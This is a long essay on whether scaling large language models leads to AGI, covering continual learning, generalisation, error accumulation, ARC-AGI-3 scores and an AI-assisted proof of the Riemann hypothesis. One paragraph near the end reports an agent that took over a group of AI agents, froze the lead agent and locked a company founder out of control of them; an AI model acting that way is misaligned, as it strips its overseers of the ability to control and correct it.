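Sutton's more basic objection is that an LLM doesn't learn from what happens to it. An animal acts, sees the result, and changes if the result surprises it. An LLM in use never changes in response to a surprise, so, he told Patel, it has no prediction of the world's response "in the substantive sense". He also argues that an LLM has no goal, and that without one there is no right or wrong thing to say, and so nothing to learn from.

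Patel objected that a model will predict how a user will respond if you ask it to. He added that partway through a mathematical problem, a model may write that it has chosen the wrong approach and start again, which looks a lot like reacting to a surprise. He also argued that reinforcement learning gives a model a goal, as it did for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

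Reinforcement learning has since spread well beyond mathematics, to tasks such as search and office work. This has somewhat weakened the complaint about goals, but not the complaint that the weights stay fixed after training. Sutton supports the second complaint with his "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and his former student Javed give examples such as what is going on in another person's mind, or the wear in one particular robot's motors. No training set could include these details in advance, however much its makers spent, so the agent has to learn them as it encounters them. Sutton and Javed reject synthetic data as a solution for the same reason.

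This is a serious objection to the claim that scale alone suffices, but a weaker one to LLMs with improvements. Even Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad in principle, though he thinks it has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, provided the model can go on learning afterwards.

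The obstacle to that is catastrophic forgetting. Adjusting a network's weights to fit a new example also disturbs the weights that hold old knowledge. Developers can avoid this by collecting examples from many users and updating the model on all of them together, as the company Cursor has done with its code-completion model. But that doesn't work for a user who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first is to give each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. The second is to keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up a network's initial randomness and the network gradually loses the ability to learn.

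Javed doubts that anyone could apply these methods to an existing model, and thinks someone would have to train a new foundation model with them from scratch. That would be expensive, but the result might still be a pretrained predictor that gets better as prediction gets better, which would put it on the LLM path as defined here. So the change described by two of the harshest critics of LLMs might still keep the LLM as the central component.

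#### Can a long context replace new weights?

Companies can already give a model new information more cheaply than by changing its weights. They put the information in the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The model's output depends on everything in the window, so a model given a manual or its own earlier notes behaves as if it had learned them. Researchers disagree about whether this could ever amount to real learning.

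Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that keeping track of information is different from building new knowledge. A person who spends twenty years in a career develops new ways of thinking, and no set of notes could give those to a 15-year-old. He then imagines a data centre full of human geniuses, sealed for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects that they would develop whole new sciences, but doesn't believe that sealed LLMs with fixed weights would develop any.

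Byrnes argues that a model can't, in practice, learn by imitation to keep improving the way a learning algorithm does. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict another program's moves as that program learns an Atari game over a million steps. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To keep improving as the other program would, the transformer would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effect of a very long series of changes to another network's weights. Byrnes thinks the only realistic way to get the results of a learning algorithm is to run the algorithm, and a system that does this is no longer imitating.

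Byrnes also proposes an experiment that nobody has done. Researchers would train an LLM on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because it would have to build each concept on the last. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices.

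The number of layers in a transformer limits how far it can build one idea on another before it must output a token. Within a single pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out, whether about this token or previous ones, so a model with 100 layers gets at most 100 such steps. It then starts again at the first layer with the same weights, so it is no more familiar with the textbook than before.

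A commenter on the post replied that writing tokens removes this limit. The model can state a conclusion in words, read it back at the first layer and build on it. A model with $L$ layers could then take up to $L \times T$ sequential steps over $T$ tokens. The model also stores intermediate results for everything in its context, and these affect the next token in much the same way as changed weights would. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its early layers.

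Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more text added to the textbook. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never learned any linear algebra, then a textbook with notes can't either. Notes do limit how much information is passed on, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the layers that produce it compute with thousands of numbers. But a long explanation contains many tokens, and people also convey difficult ideas through the narrow channel of words. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at using notes this way and became somewhat less confident during the exchange, but still found it plausible that a near-future model could do it.

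Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026. It uses a separate network to turn a document into a small set of additional weights for an LLM, without the usual long training. This moves new information from the context into the weights, though Byrnes doesn't count it as the kind of learning he means. A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues more generally that continual learning may be a property of a whole system even if the LLM inside it never changes. Databases and notes can add new facts to such a system. Byrnes replies that a man from 30,000 BC with a database of laser engineering could look up anything in it but wouldn't understand any of it.

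Developers could also treat successive versions of a model as a single learner, training each one on records of what the previous version did. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom accepts that monthly updates like this might produce very powerful coding agents, but denies that they are continual learning. The distinction may not matter much to a company that wants a programmer. It matters more for work that depends on one client's habits, since those may never enter the shared training data, or may enter it months too late.

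The commenter who defended long contexts thought AI systems might automate AI research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra on the job, because the field already has its main concepts and many easy improvements remain. If so, LLMs could find the approach that replaces them even if Byrnes is right about LLMs.

Of the critics' arguments, Byrnes's comes closest to showing that something is impossible, and if he is right, money spent on longer contexts won't help. But his argument is about fixed weights, and he presents it as a narrow point, warning readers not to infer that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. He also believes that nobody can turn LLM post-training into a real continual learning algorithm, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, but he doesn't argue for this in the post. The claim that no amount of money would be enough depends on that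 belief being correct.

The lack of lasting learning already limits what people can do with these models. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* attributes their limited use to missing capabilities, rejecting the common explanation that businesses are just slow to adopt new technology. It still predicts AGI within a decade or two.

### Generalising from little data

LLMs need far more language than people do. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound on what a child hears at about a million words a month, or 60 million words by age five and roughly 200 million by age twenty. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, about 2,500 times the age-twenty figure, and K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion, about 75,000 times that figure.

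The claim that children learn from less data than LLMs is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument that they take in more. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) asks whether a three-year-old's training data is smaller than the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Llama 65B, an earlier open model from Meta. It isn't if we count everything that comes in through the eyes. A critic who claims both that children take in more data than LLMs and that they learn from less has to explain why vision counts in only one of the comparisons. A plausible answer is that seeing the world teaches physics but does little for grammar or algebra. However, this weakens the case that AGI needs all that video.

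Sutskever has a better way to separate what people learn from what they start with, which is to compare ancient skills with recent ones. He told Patel that evolution may have given us a lot of built-in help with seeing and moving, since our ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. That may be part of why a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. But evolution can't have prepared us for mathematics or programming, so if people also learn those quickly and reliably, they probably just have a better way of learning. His one reservation was that neurons may do more computing than we think.

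Sutskever used an analogy to explain why models do so well on tests and less well at work. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most of us would expect the second to have the better career. Models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever concluded that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He expects current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out", and doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. In November 2025 he estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

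Sutton blames the training method. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds solutions to the problems it is given, but nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to new ones. He told Patel that when models do generalise, it is because researchers tinkered until they found a design that did. Patel replied that the range of generalisation has grown from simple sums to Olympiad problems, and that coding agents now write programs that are better designed as well as correct. Sutton answered that nobody knows what the models had already been trained on. This is a fair criticism of LLMs as scientific experiments, but it doesn't show that their abilities will stop growing.

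#### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of abstract reasoning, has argued since 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he says skill itself is the wrong thing to measure because unlimited training data lets developers make a system as skilled at a task as they like, which hides how little the system can do on its own.

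*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* illustrates the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire one with MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th without being trained on it. DeepMind could have trained it to play the 58th, but the ability to acquire that skill belongs to the training process and the people who run it, not to the trained network. Similarly, an LLM company that builds a new practice environment for each kind of office work can pay to give its model almost any skill.

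Sutskever draws the same distinction when he says that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because a human lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it. His target is something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. A model that had separately mastered every existing occupation might still be unintelligent by Chollet's standard, but it would be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's if it were cheap enough. So whether money can buy AGI one skill at a time depends partly on which definition of AGI we use.

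Gary Marcus has made a version of this complaint since the late 1990s, before LLMs existed. He argues that neural networks do well on inputs like those they trained on and fail on inputs outside that range. In his simplest example, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which end in 0, during training. A person shown 1010 and similar examples quickly sees that the task is to copy the input, and copies 1111 correctly. The network tends to answer 1110, because the last digit of the correct output was always 0 in training.

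The example shows only that a network can fit all its data and still miss the rule. A network that applied the same weights at each position would probably copy the last digit correctly, because its training would have included both 0 and 1 at other positions. Adding odd numbers to the training data would also solve the problem. LLM developers broaden their training data in the same way at a much larger scale, and the more they include, the fewer inputs fall outside its range. Marcus can reply that the real world always contains something new, which is also Sutton's point about the big world.

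*AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately generous estimate that a child hears about 105 million words by the age of four. It infers that a general intelligence would learn more efficiently than an LLM, and that larger models are therefore unlikely to bring the breakthroughs their makers hope for. But a system that needs 75,000 times as much language as a person can still learn the language, as LLMs have, so the inefficiency only makes training more expensive.

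Poor generalisation becomes a more serious problem when the data doesn't exist. If a fault in a factory's machinery occurs twice in a decade and a model needs a thousand examples to recognise it, the owners can't buy the other 998. They could simulate them, but only if somebody already understood the fault. Poor generalisation therefore limits what LLMs can do in work where cases are rare and unlike anything on record. Whether that limit rules out AGI depends on how much human work involves such cases and on whether models generalise better as they grow, which none of these critics has disproved.

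### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun has also argued, in talks since 2023, that LLMs are unreliable because of the way they produce text. Each token depends on those before it. If there is a probability $e$ that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each token, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 times. LeCun concluded that no amount of tuning would fix this, and that the next kind of system should plan its answer before giving it.

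The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every token, and that a single error permanently ruins the answer. Under those assumptions, it would apply to any agent that works in steps. Human programmers make far more than one mistake in 10,000 keystrokes, but they still finish programs because they notice most of their mistakes and fix them.

Suppose a model can do this too. While it is on track, it goes wrong with probability $e$ at each token. While it is off track, it notices and repairs the mistake with probability $r$ at each token. If $p_t$ is the chance that it is on track after $t$ tokens, then

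$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t)$$

and over a long answer $p_t$ settles at $r/(r+e)$. With $e$ still at one in a thousand and $r$ at 2 per cent, so that a repair takes 50 tokens on average, the model is on track about 95 per cent of the time. The length of the answer no longer matters. Reasoning models do write out corrections of this kind, such as the change of approach that Patel described to Sutton.

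Checking finished answers also helps. If each attempt succeeds 37 per cent of the time and a reliable test can detect success, ten independent attempts include at least one success about 99 per cent of the time. This takes ten times the computing power, which is inefficient, but money can easily buy it.

Even on LeCun's assumptions, small reductions in the error rate $e$ have large effects. Cutting it from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises the success rate at 1,000 tokens from 37 to 90 per cent. The length at which a model gets half its answers right also rises, from about 700 tokens to about 7,000. This may be one reason why progress can feel sudden. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois discusses reducing step-by-step error rates and says reliability has crossed the threshold at which AI tools begin to feel useful in practice.

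So the formula doesn't show that LLMs can't reach AGI. It could show that only if $e$ had a minimum that no training could lower and errors couldn't be corrected. Some errors can't be corrected by generating more text, such as sending a payment to the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a file. LeCun's formula is a reasonable guide for an agent that takes a long series of such actions.

A model also has to recognise an error before it can correct it. Sutskever described to Patel a model that apologises for a bug, introduces a second one while fixing it, and then brings back the first when told about the second. The same misunderstanding produces each error, so the errors aren't independent and more attempts of the same kind won't help much. Such failures come less from generating one token at a time than from the model's poor understanding of the program, which is a problem of generalisation.

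## What have large language models done that critics said they could not, and what remains undone?

Some critics of LLMs have named specific things that the models would never do, or would not do for decades, and these claims are the easiest to check. Yann LeCun made one of the clearest in January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, everyone knows the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

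Chatbots were answering LeCun's question correctly by 2023. The interview had put the answer into text by then, so a correct reply to his exact question might only be recall. But the models also handle variations, such as a cup on a tray that someone carries upstairs. LeCun wrongly assumed that text can't teach a rule unless some passage states it. Books and websites often describe luggage on trains and crockery on trays, and a network that predicts such passages well has to capture the rule somehow.

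His argument about accumulating errors has also met a hard test. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines of computer code, and the checking software found no errors. If each line had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct proof would have been

$$(1-10^{-6})^{17{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-17} \approx 4\times 10^{-8}$$

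or about one in 24 million. The errors plainly didn't accumulate, because software rejected faulty steps and the model could try again. LeCun's formula still describes text that nothing checks. So a lot depends on how much of the work we want from AGI can be checked as it goes along.

### Three tests of learning something new

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system acquires new skills. In the first two, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The second test uses harder rules, often several at once. The third consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it.

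| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 0%; GPT-4o in 2024, about 5% | OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power; Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Low single digits | Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% | Claude Opus 5 in July, 30.2%; GPT-6 Astra in September, 62.7% or 99.9% |

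The first test held out for five years, the second for about one, and the third for six months.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, come from the same model run with different software. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the software sends the model a separate request for each one. The model retains nothing between requests, so it can use its earlier work only if the software sends that work back. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, says that ARC Prize's standard software returns only the notes that the model saved. The alternative software uses features that OpenAI designed, and it also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

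With the notebook alone, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move. It rose from 17.5 per cent at the low setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, although Astra did better with reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than at the low setting. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, including none. Even the lowest of these scores is 34 points above its best with the standard software, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The better runs also cost less, and they used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that both versions solved. Astra could evidently work out most of the games either way, but with the standard software it kept losing what it had worked out and having to recover it.

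The 62.7 per cent measures how well Astra learns a new game when it must decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. The 99.9 per cent shows that it learns nearly all of these games when it can keep its working. Astra's weights didn't change in either case, so a fresh copy would have to learn each game again. The results still count against the view that a model with fixed weights can't learn anything new from its context, at least when the new thing is as small as a game. They don't show whether a context could replace twenty years in a career, which was Steven Byrnes's example.

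ARC Prize also wrongly predicted, before the launch, that AI would still need many more moves than people to learn a game, even when it succeeded. It had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at its maximum setting beat that baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer moves on average.

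Astra did this partly by writing compact symbolic notes about where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, where it could also run code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then another to compare its predictions with what happened. Richard Sutton had complained that LLMs don't really predict how the world will respond, so nothing can surprise them. In this game, Astra made explicit predictions and checked them. But the game had fixed rules and no chance events, like all the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Sutton's complaint was mainly about a world too large and varied for such programs.

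Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "a meaningful step change" both in solving unfamiliar environments and in learning to do so efficiently. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians and forecasters also underestimated the models. In November 2025 the mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee compared AI to a bright graduate student and thought it might reach the level of a postdoctoral researcher within a few years, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025).

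Six months later, an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI then announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

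Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from a known set of exceptions. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of the forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the blog thezvi. Thirty-five days earlier, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had said that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050. The Metaculus forecast was about 2035. The mathematician Daniel Litt lost a bet he had made at even odds in December 2024. Understanding AI reports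 that superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

#### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the approach. He had been working on a simplified version of the problem, in which two quite different ideas combined to give an easy proof of a famous related result. He steered the work towards a setting where the same combination might apply to the hypothesis itself. Claude then supplied steps he had not foreseen. For example, the argument depends on a chain of transformations, and Claude suggested using about $\sqrt{X}$ of them to count primes up to $X$. Alpöge wrote that Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

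He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. So he could not have supplied those parts himself. Still, he is the only source for who did what, and he works for Claude's maker, which had gone public the day before. He also used an internal version of the model that outsiders can't test, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

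Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, told the New York Times that the pair were like a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* People and AI divided the work similarly in other results from the same weeks. GPT-6 Astra helped to put the Standard Model of particle physics on a discrete grid, a long-standing problem in theoretical physics. VentureBeat reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof. But VentureBeat also describes a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline that she ran from her laptop, so the person guiding the AI doesn't always need to be a leading expert.

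Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, doubted that any human was about to find this proof. But Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for nearly twelve years without AI, may have been close to finding a different one. On the same day, he released an incomplete proof that his former supervisor called credible and without major gaps.

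#### What software checked and what remains for people

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. The next day, the two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

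Checking the statement matters as much as checking the proof. Lean guarantees only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, which could differ subtly from the real conjecture. Early press reports noted that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the two matched. The certificate resolves this concern, because two tools found that Alpöge's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. Jennifer Nielsen, a physics graduate student, has claimed since the first day that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis. Singal (2026) found in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that experts have not accepted this claim.

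Traditional peer review has barely begun, and no human yet fully understands the proof. Andrew Granville, a number theorist, told *Nature* that the release was "garbled" and should have come with an intelligible exposition, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But progress has been quick, with a team at Anthropic using Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines and readable accounts starting to appear. The Clay Institute's rules require publication and then at least two years for mathematicians to come to accept the result, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. In early December the institute's president said it had not decided what to do about the prize.

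Other recent results have weaker support. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also released a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations on 20 November, but it depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet published. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. The question is related to the P versus NP problem. Lean accepted both proofs, but Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements matched the mathematical claims.

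It is also unclear how original the ideas are. In March, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. OpenAI's October results included a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says this proof mostly combined things people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis is quite different. If the full proof turns out to connect known areas in a new way, it would fit one of Tao's two descriptions and be hard to dismiss as mere recombination.

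### Does the success belong to the language model?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that an LLM achieved them, because the model was combined with search, tools and checking software. Gary Marcus explained Claude Code's performance this way, but he did not provide the comparisons needed to test his explanation, which ARC-AGI-3 makes possible.

In July OpenAI tested its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two features that later helped Astra. The title of the resulting article, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), gives the size of the gain. Sol had scored 7.8 per cent with the standard software. If the tripling applies to that score, the four combinations look like this:

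| | Standard software | Software that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points with the standard software and about 77 with the better software. The better software adds about 15 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Each change adds more when combined with the other, so we can't give either a fixed share of the credit, but the change of model made more difference than the change of software in both comparisons. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which combines the two effects, and TNW admits that its own coverage did the same.

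In mathematics, much of the system around the LLM consists of more LLMs. In August Anthropic released a paper, with its model Claude as the named author, proving that at least two-thirds of the zeros in question lie on Riemann's line (Claude, 2026). An engineer posed the problem and guided the work. According to Anthropic, a coordinating agent launched about sixty sub-agents. Whenever one claimed a theorem, the coordinator sent it to "hostile referee agents", which were told to find the error and could not read each other's reports. Only two of the sub-agents contributed core ideas. AI agents did both the searching and the checking, and the method mostly adds a way to use more computing power.

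Lean is a better example of something separate. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls it "an older style of computation", literal where an AI model is fuzzy and statistical. Marcus could fairly call Claude and Lean together a neurosymbolic system. But Lean has existed since the early 2010s, and its checker can only accept or reject what somebody gives it. The ideas came from Alpöge and Claude. Lean's check gave everyone else a reason to believe the result. Lean may also have caught mistakes as the two worked, but it is hard to tell how much that helped.

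Cost is another reason for caution. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports, citing the Guardian, that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. Buckmaster also said that OpenAI reached its answer by the approach he and Alpöge were already taking with AI's help. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. If Buckmaster is right about the approach, part of the credit belongs to human ideas that the company didn't pay for.

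If we define the LLM path by where the money goes, all these systems are on it, because a better model improves the whole system. They refute critics who said that no system built around an LLM could do such things. Critics who meant only a bare network with no tools may still be right, but companies don't sell bare networks, and nobody needs one to be AGI.

### What remains weak

The successes came in tasks where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, which is not true of most work. Introducing his interview in *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that science can take decades or even millennia to confirm a correct idea. Copernicus's theory at first made worse predictions than Ptolemy's, so a training process that rewarded accurate prediction would have taught a model to reject it.

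In late November a researcher at OpenAI published an 83-page theory of quantum gravity, which he had developed with Astra over about 400 million tokens. The theory is unverified and physicists dispute it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* considers it a failure, and argues that AI will do less well the more a field depends on experiment. That seems right about speed, because better theorizing doesn't make an experiment run faster.

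#### Robots and learning by demonstration

LeCun's newer challenges are about physical skills, and none of the results above came from a robot. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him in 2024 asking why AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, like any 17-year-old, or learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, like any ten-year-old. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they don't meet the driving challenge, because their developers needed millions of miles of driving data. A robot that could load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen after one demonstration would meet the dishwasher challenge.

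Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a pretrained model can learn some new tasks from less experience than people need. However, it had only a few possible actions in each game, and the same action always had the same effect. We don't yet know how much of that efficiency Astra would keep in a kitchen, where the effect of an action can depend on whether a plate is wet, chipped or stuck to another plate.

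#### Learning that lasts

None of the 2026 results required a model to keep what it had learned after the task ended. Alpöge can apply what he learned from the proof to his next problem, but Claude can do so only if someone puts the proof in its context or trains a later version on it. Sholto Douglas expected a solution to continual learning during 2026. Only a few weeks of the year remain, and neither the mathematics nor the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that anyone has found one.

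#### Reliability on long tasks

Agents still fail in ways that a competent employee wouldn't. In November, Mowshowitz relayed a case on his blog, thezvi, from a small company that ran a group of AI agents. One of its founders asked the lead agent about an old security flaw, which triggered a content filter that stopped the agent. Another agent, running on a newer version of Astra, then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the founder out of his main means of controlling the agents. We can't infer from one anecdote how often this happens. But it shows why the accuracy of individual steps is a poor guide to reliability, since each agent may have responded sensibly to what it could see.

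Mowshowitz considers writing another weak spot, although he also quotes a researcher who finds one of the newest models excellent at it. Alpöge's experience suggests that the models' abilities are uneven. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that he called his attempt at a readable version of the proof an "unreadable travesty of slop", though he later said the page count he gave for it was a joke. No program can reject bad explanations the way Lean could reject false steps in the proof.

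Understanding AI suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding involves many small tasks and people who change their minds, and there is no checker to confirm that the plan is right. Most office jobs are full of this kind of work, so under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, planning a wedding would count for more than solving a Millennium problem.

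### What a passed test proves

Later LLM results showed that LeCun was wrong about the table, and that Tao was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis unless Anthropic's unreleased model counts as "beyond current AI". But neither result shows that an LLM is enough for AGI, because a system can pass any finite list of tests and still lack an ability that none of them required.

How far a passed test should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought it was if LLMs are the wrong path. With $q$ again as the probability that LLMs are the right path, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

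$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right path})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong path})}$$

Two sceptics might both put $q$ at 30 per cent and both think an LLM would have had an 80 per cent chance of passing if LLMs are the right path. If the first gave it a 20 per cent chance of passing if LLMs are the wrong path, he should now raise $q$ to about 63 per cent. If the second gave it 70 per cent, he should raise $q$ only to about 33 per cent. Sutton is closer to the second. He already regarded mathematics as a special case, so he can consistently treat the Riemann hypothesis as minor evidence, while someone who had named research mathematics as the thing LLMs would never do cannot.

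But anyone can claim afterwards to have been the second sceptic. A critic who insists that LLMs lack "real understanding" but names no task they will fail because of this has made a claim that no evidence could count against. Some believers have the same problem when they blame every failure on too little computing power and never say how much would be enough.

ARC Prize openly launches a harder test whenever models master the last one. This can look like moving the goalposts, but the series is meant to find the gap that remains between AI and people, and each test consists of specific tasks that people can do. The time between launch and success has been shrinking, which is some evidence that this kind of task doesn't require whatever the models lack, though developers have also had years to learn what the tests are like.

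In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great feat of helicopter technology that would have nothing to do with mountaineering. What the proof means for an AGI timeline depends on what we want from AGI. If AGI means doing people's work, the AI has done the work here and its method doesn't matter. But a mathematician who found the proof would probably have developed the skill and resourcefulness to solve many other problems, and we can't infer the same about an AI.

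For the same reason, we would probably learn less from a proof of another famous theorem than from some more modest tests. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on a huge amount of existing number theory, which Claude could have absorbed in training. We would learn more from Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, because a model that passed it would have learned a whole subject that was new to it.

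## What does more money buy if large language models are the right path?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made one of the strongest claims for what money can do. In an interview from around the time of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, he said people used to ask how long AGI would take, and the better question now is how much it would cost. "If you have enough money to buy enough compute, you can build it today," he said, according to Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long*. He admitted this would mean buying all the compute in the world.

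Nobody has enough money to test that claim, but we can look at what a smaller sum buys in each stage of the process that might lead to AGI. A company pays for chips, power and staff, uses them to train a model, gets a lower loss, and hopes that the lower loss brings new capabilities. The return becomes harder to predict at each stage.

### From money to compute

The first stage is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a company rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. These round numbers are roughly right for the chips of 2024. Then

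$$\frac{4\times10^{14}\times 3{,}600}{2} \approx 7\times10^{17}\ \text{operations per dollar}$$

At that price, $100 million buys about $7\times10^{25}$ operations, and twice the money buys twice as many, as long as suppliers have enough chips and power to sell. Supply has grown quickly so far. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022.

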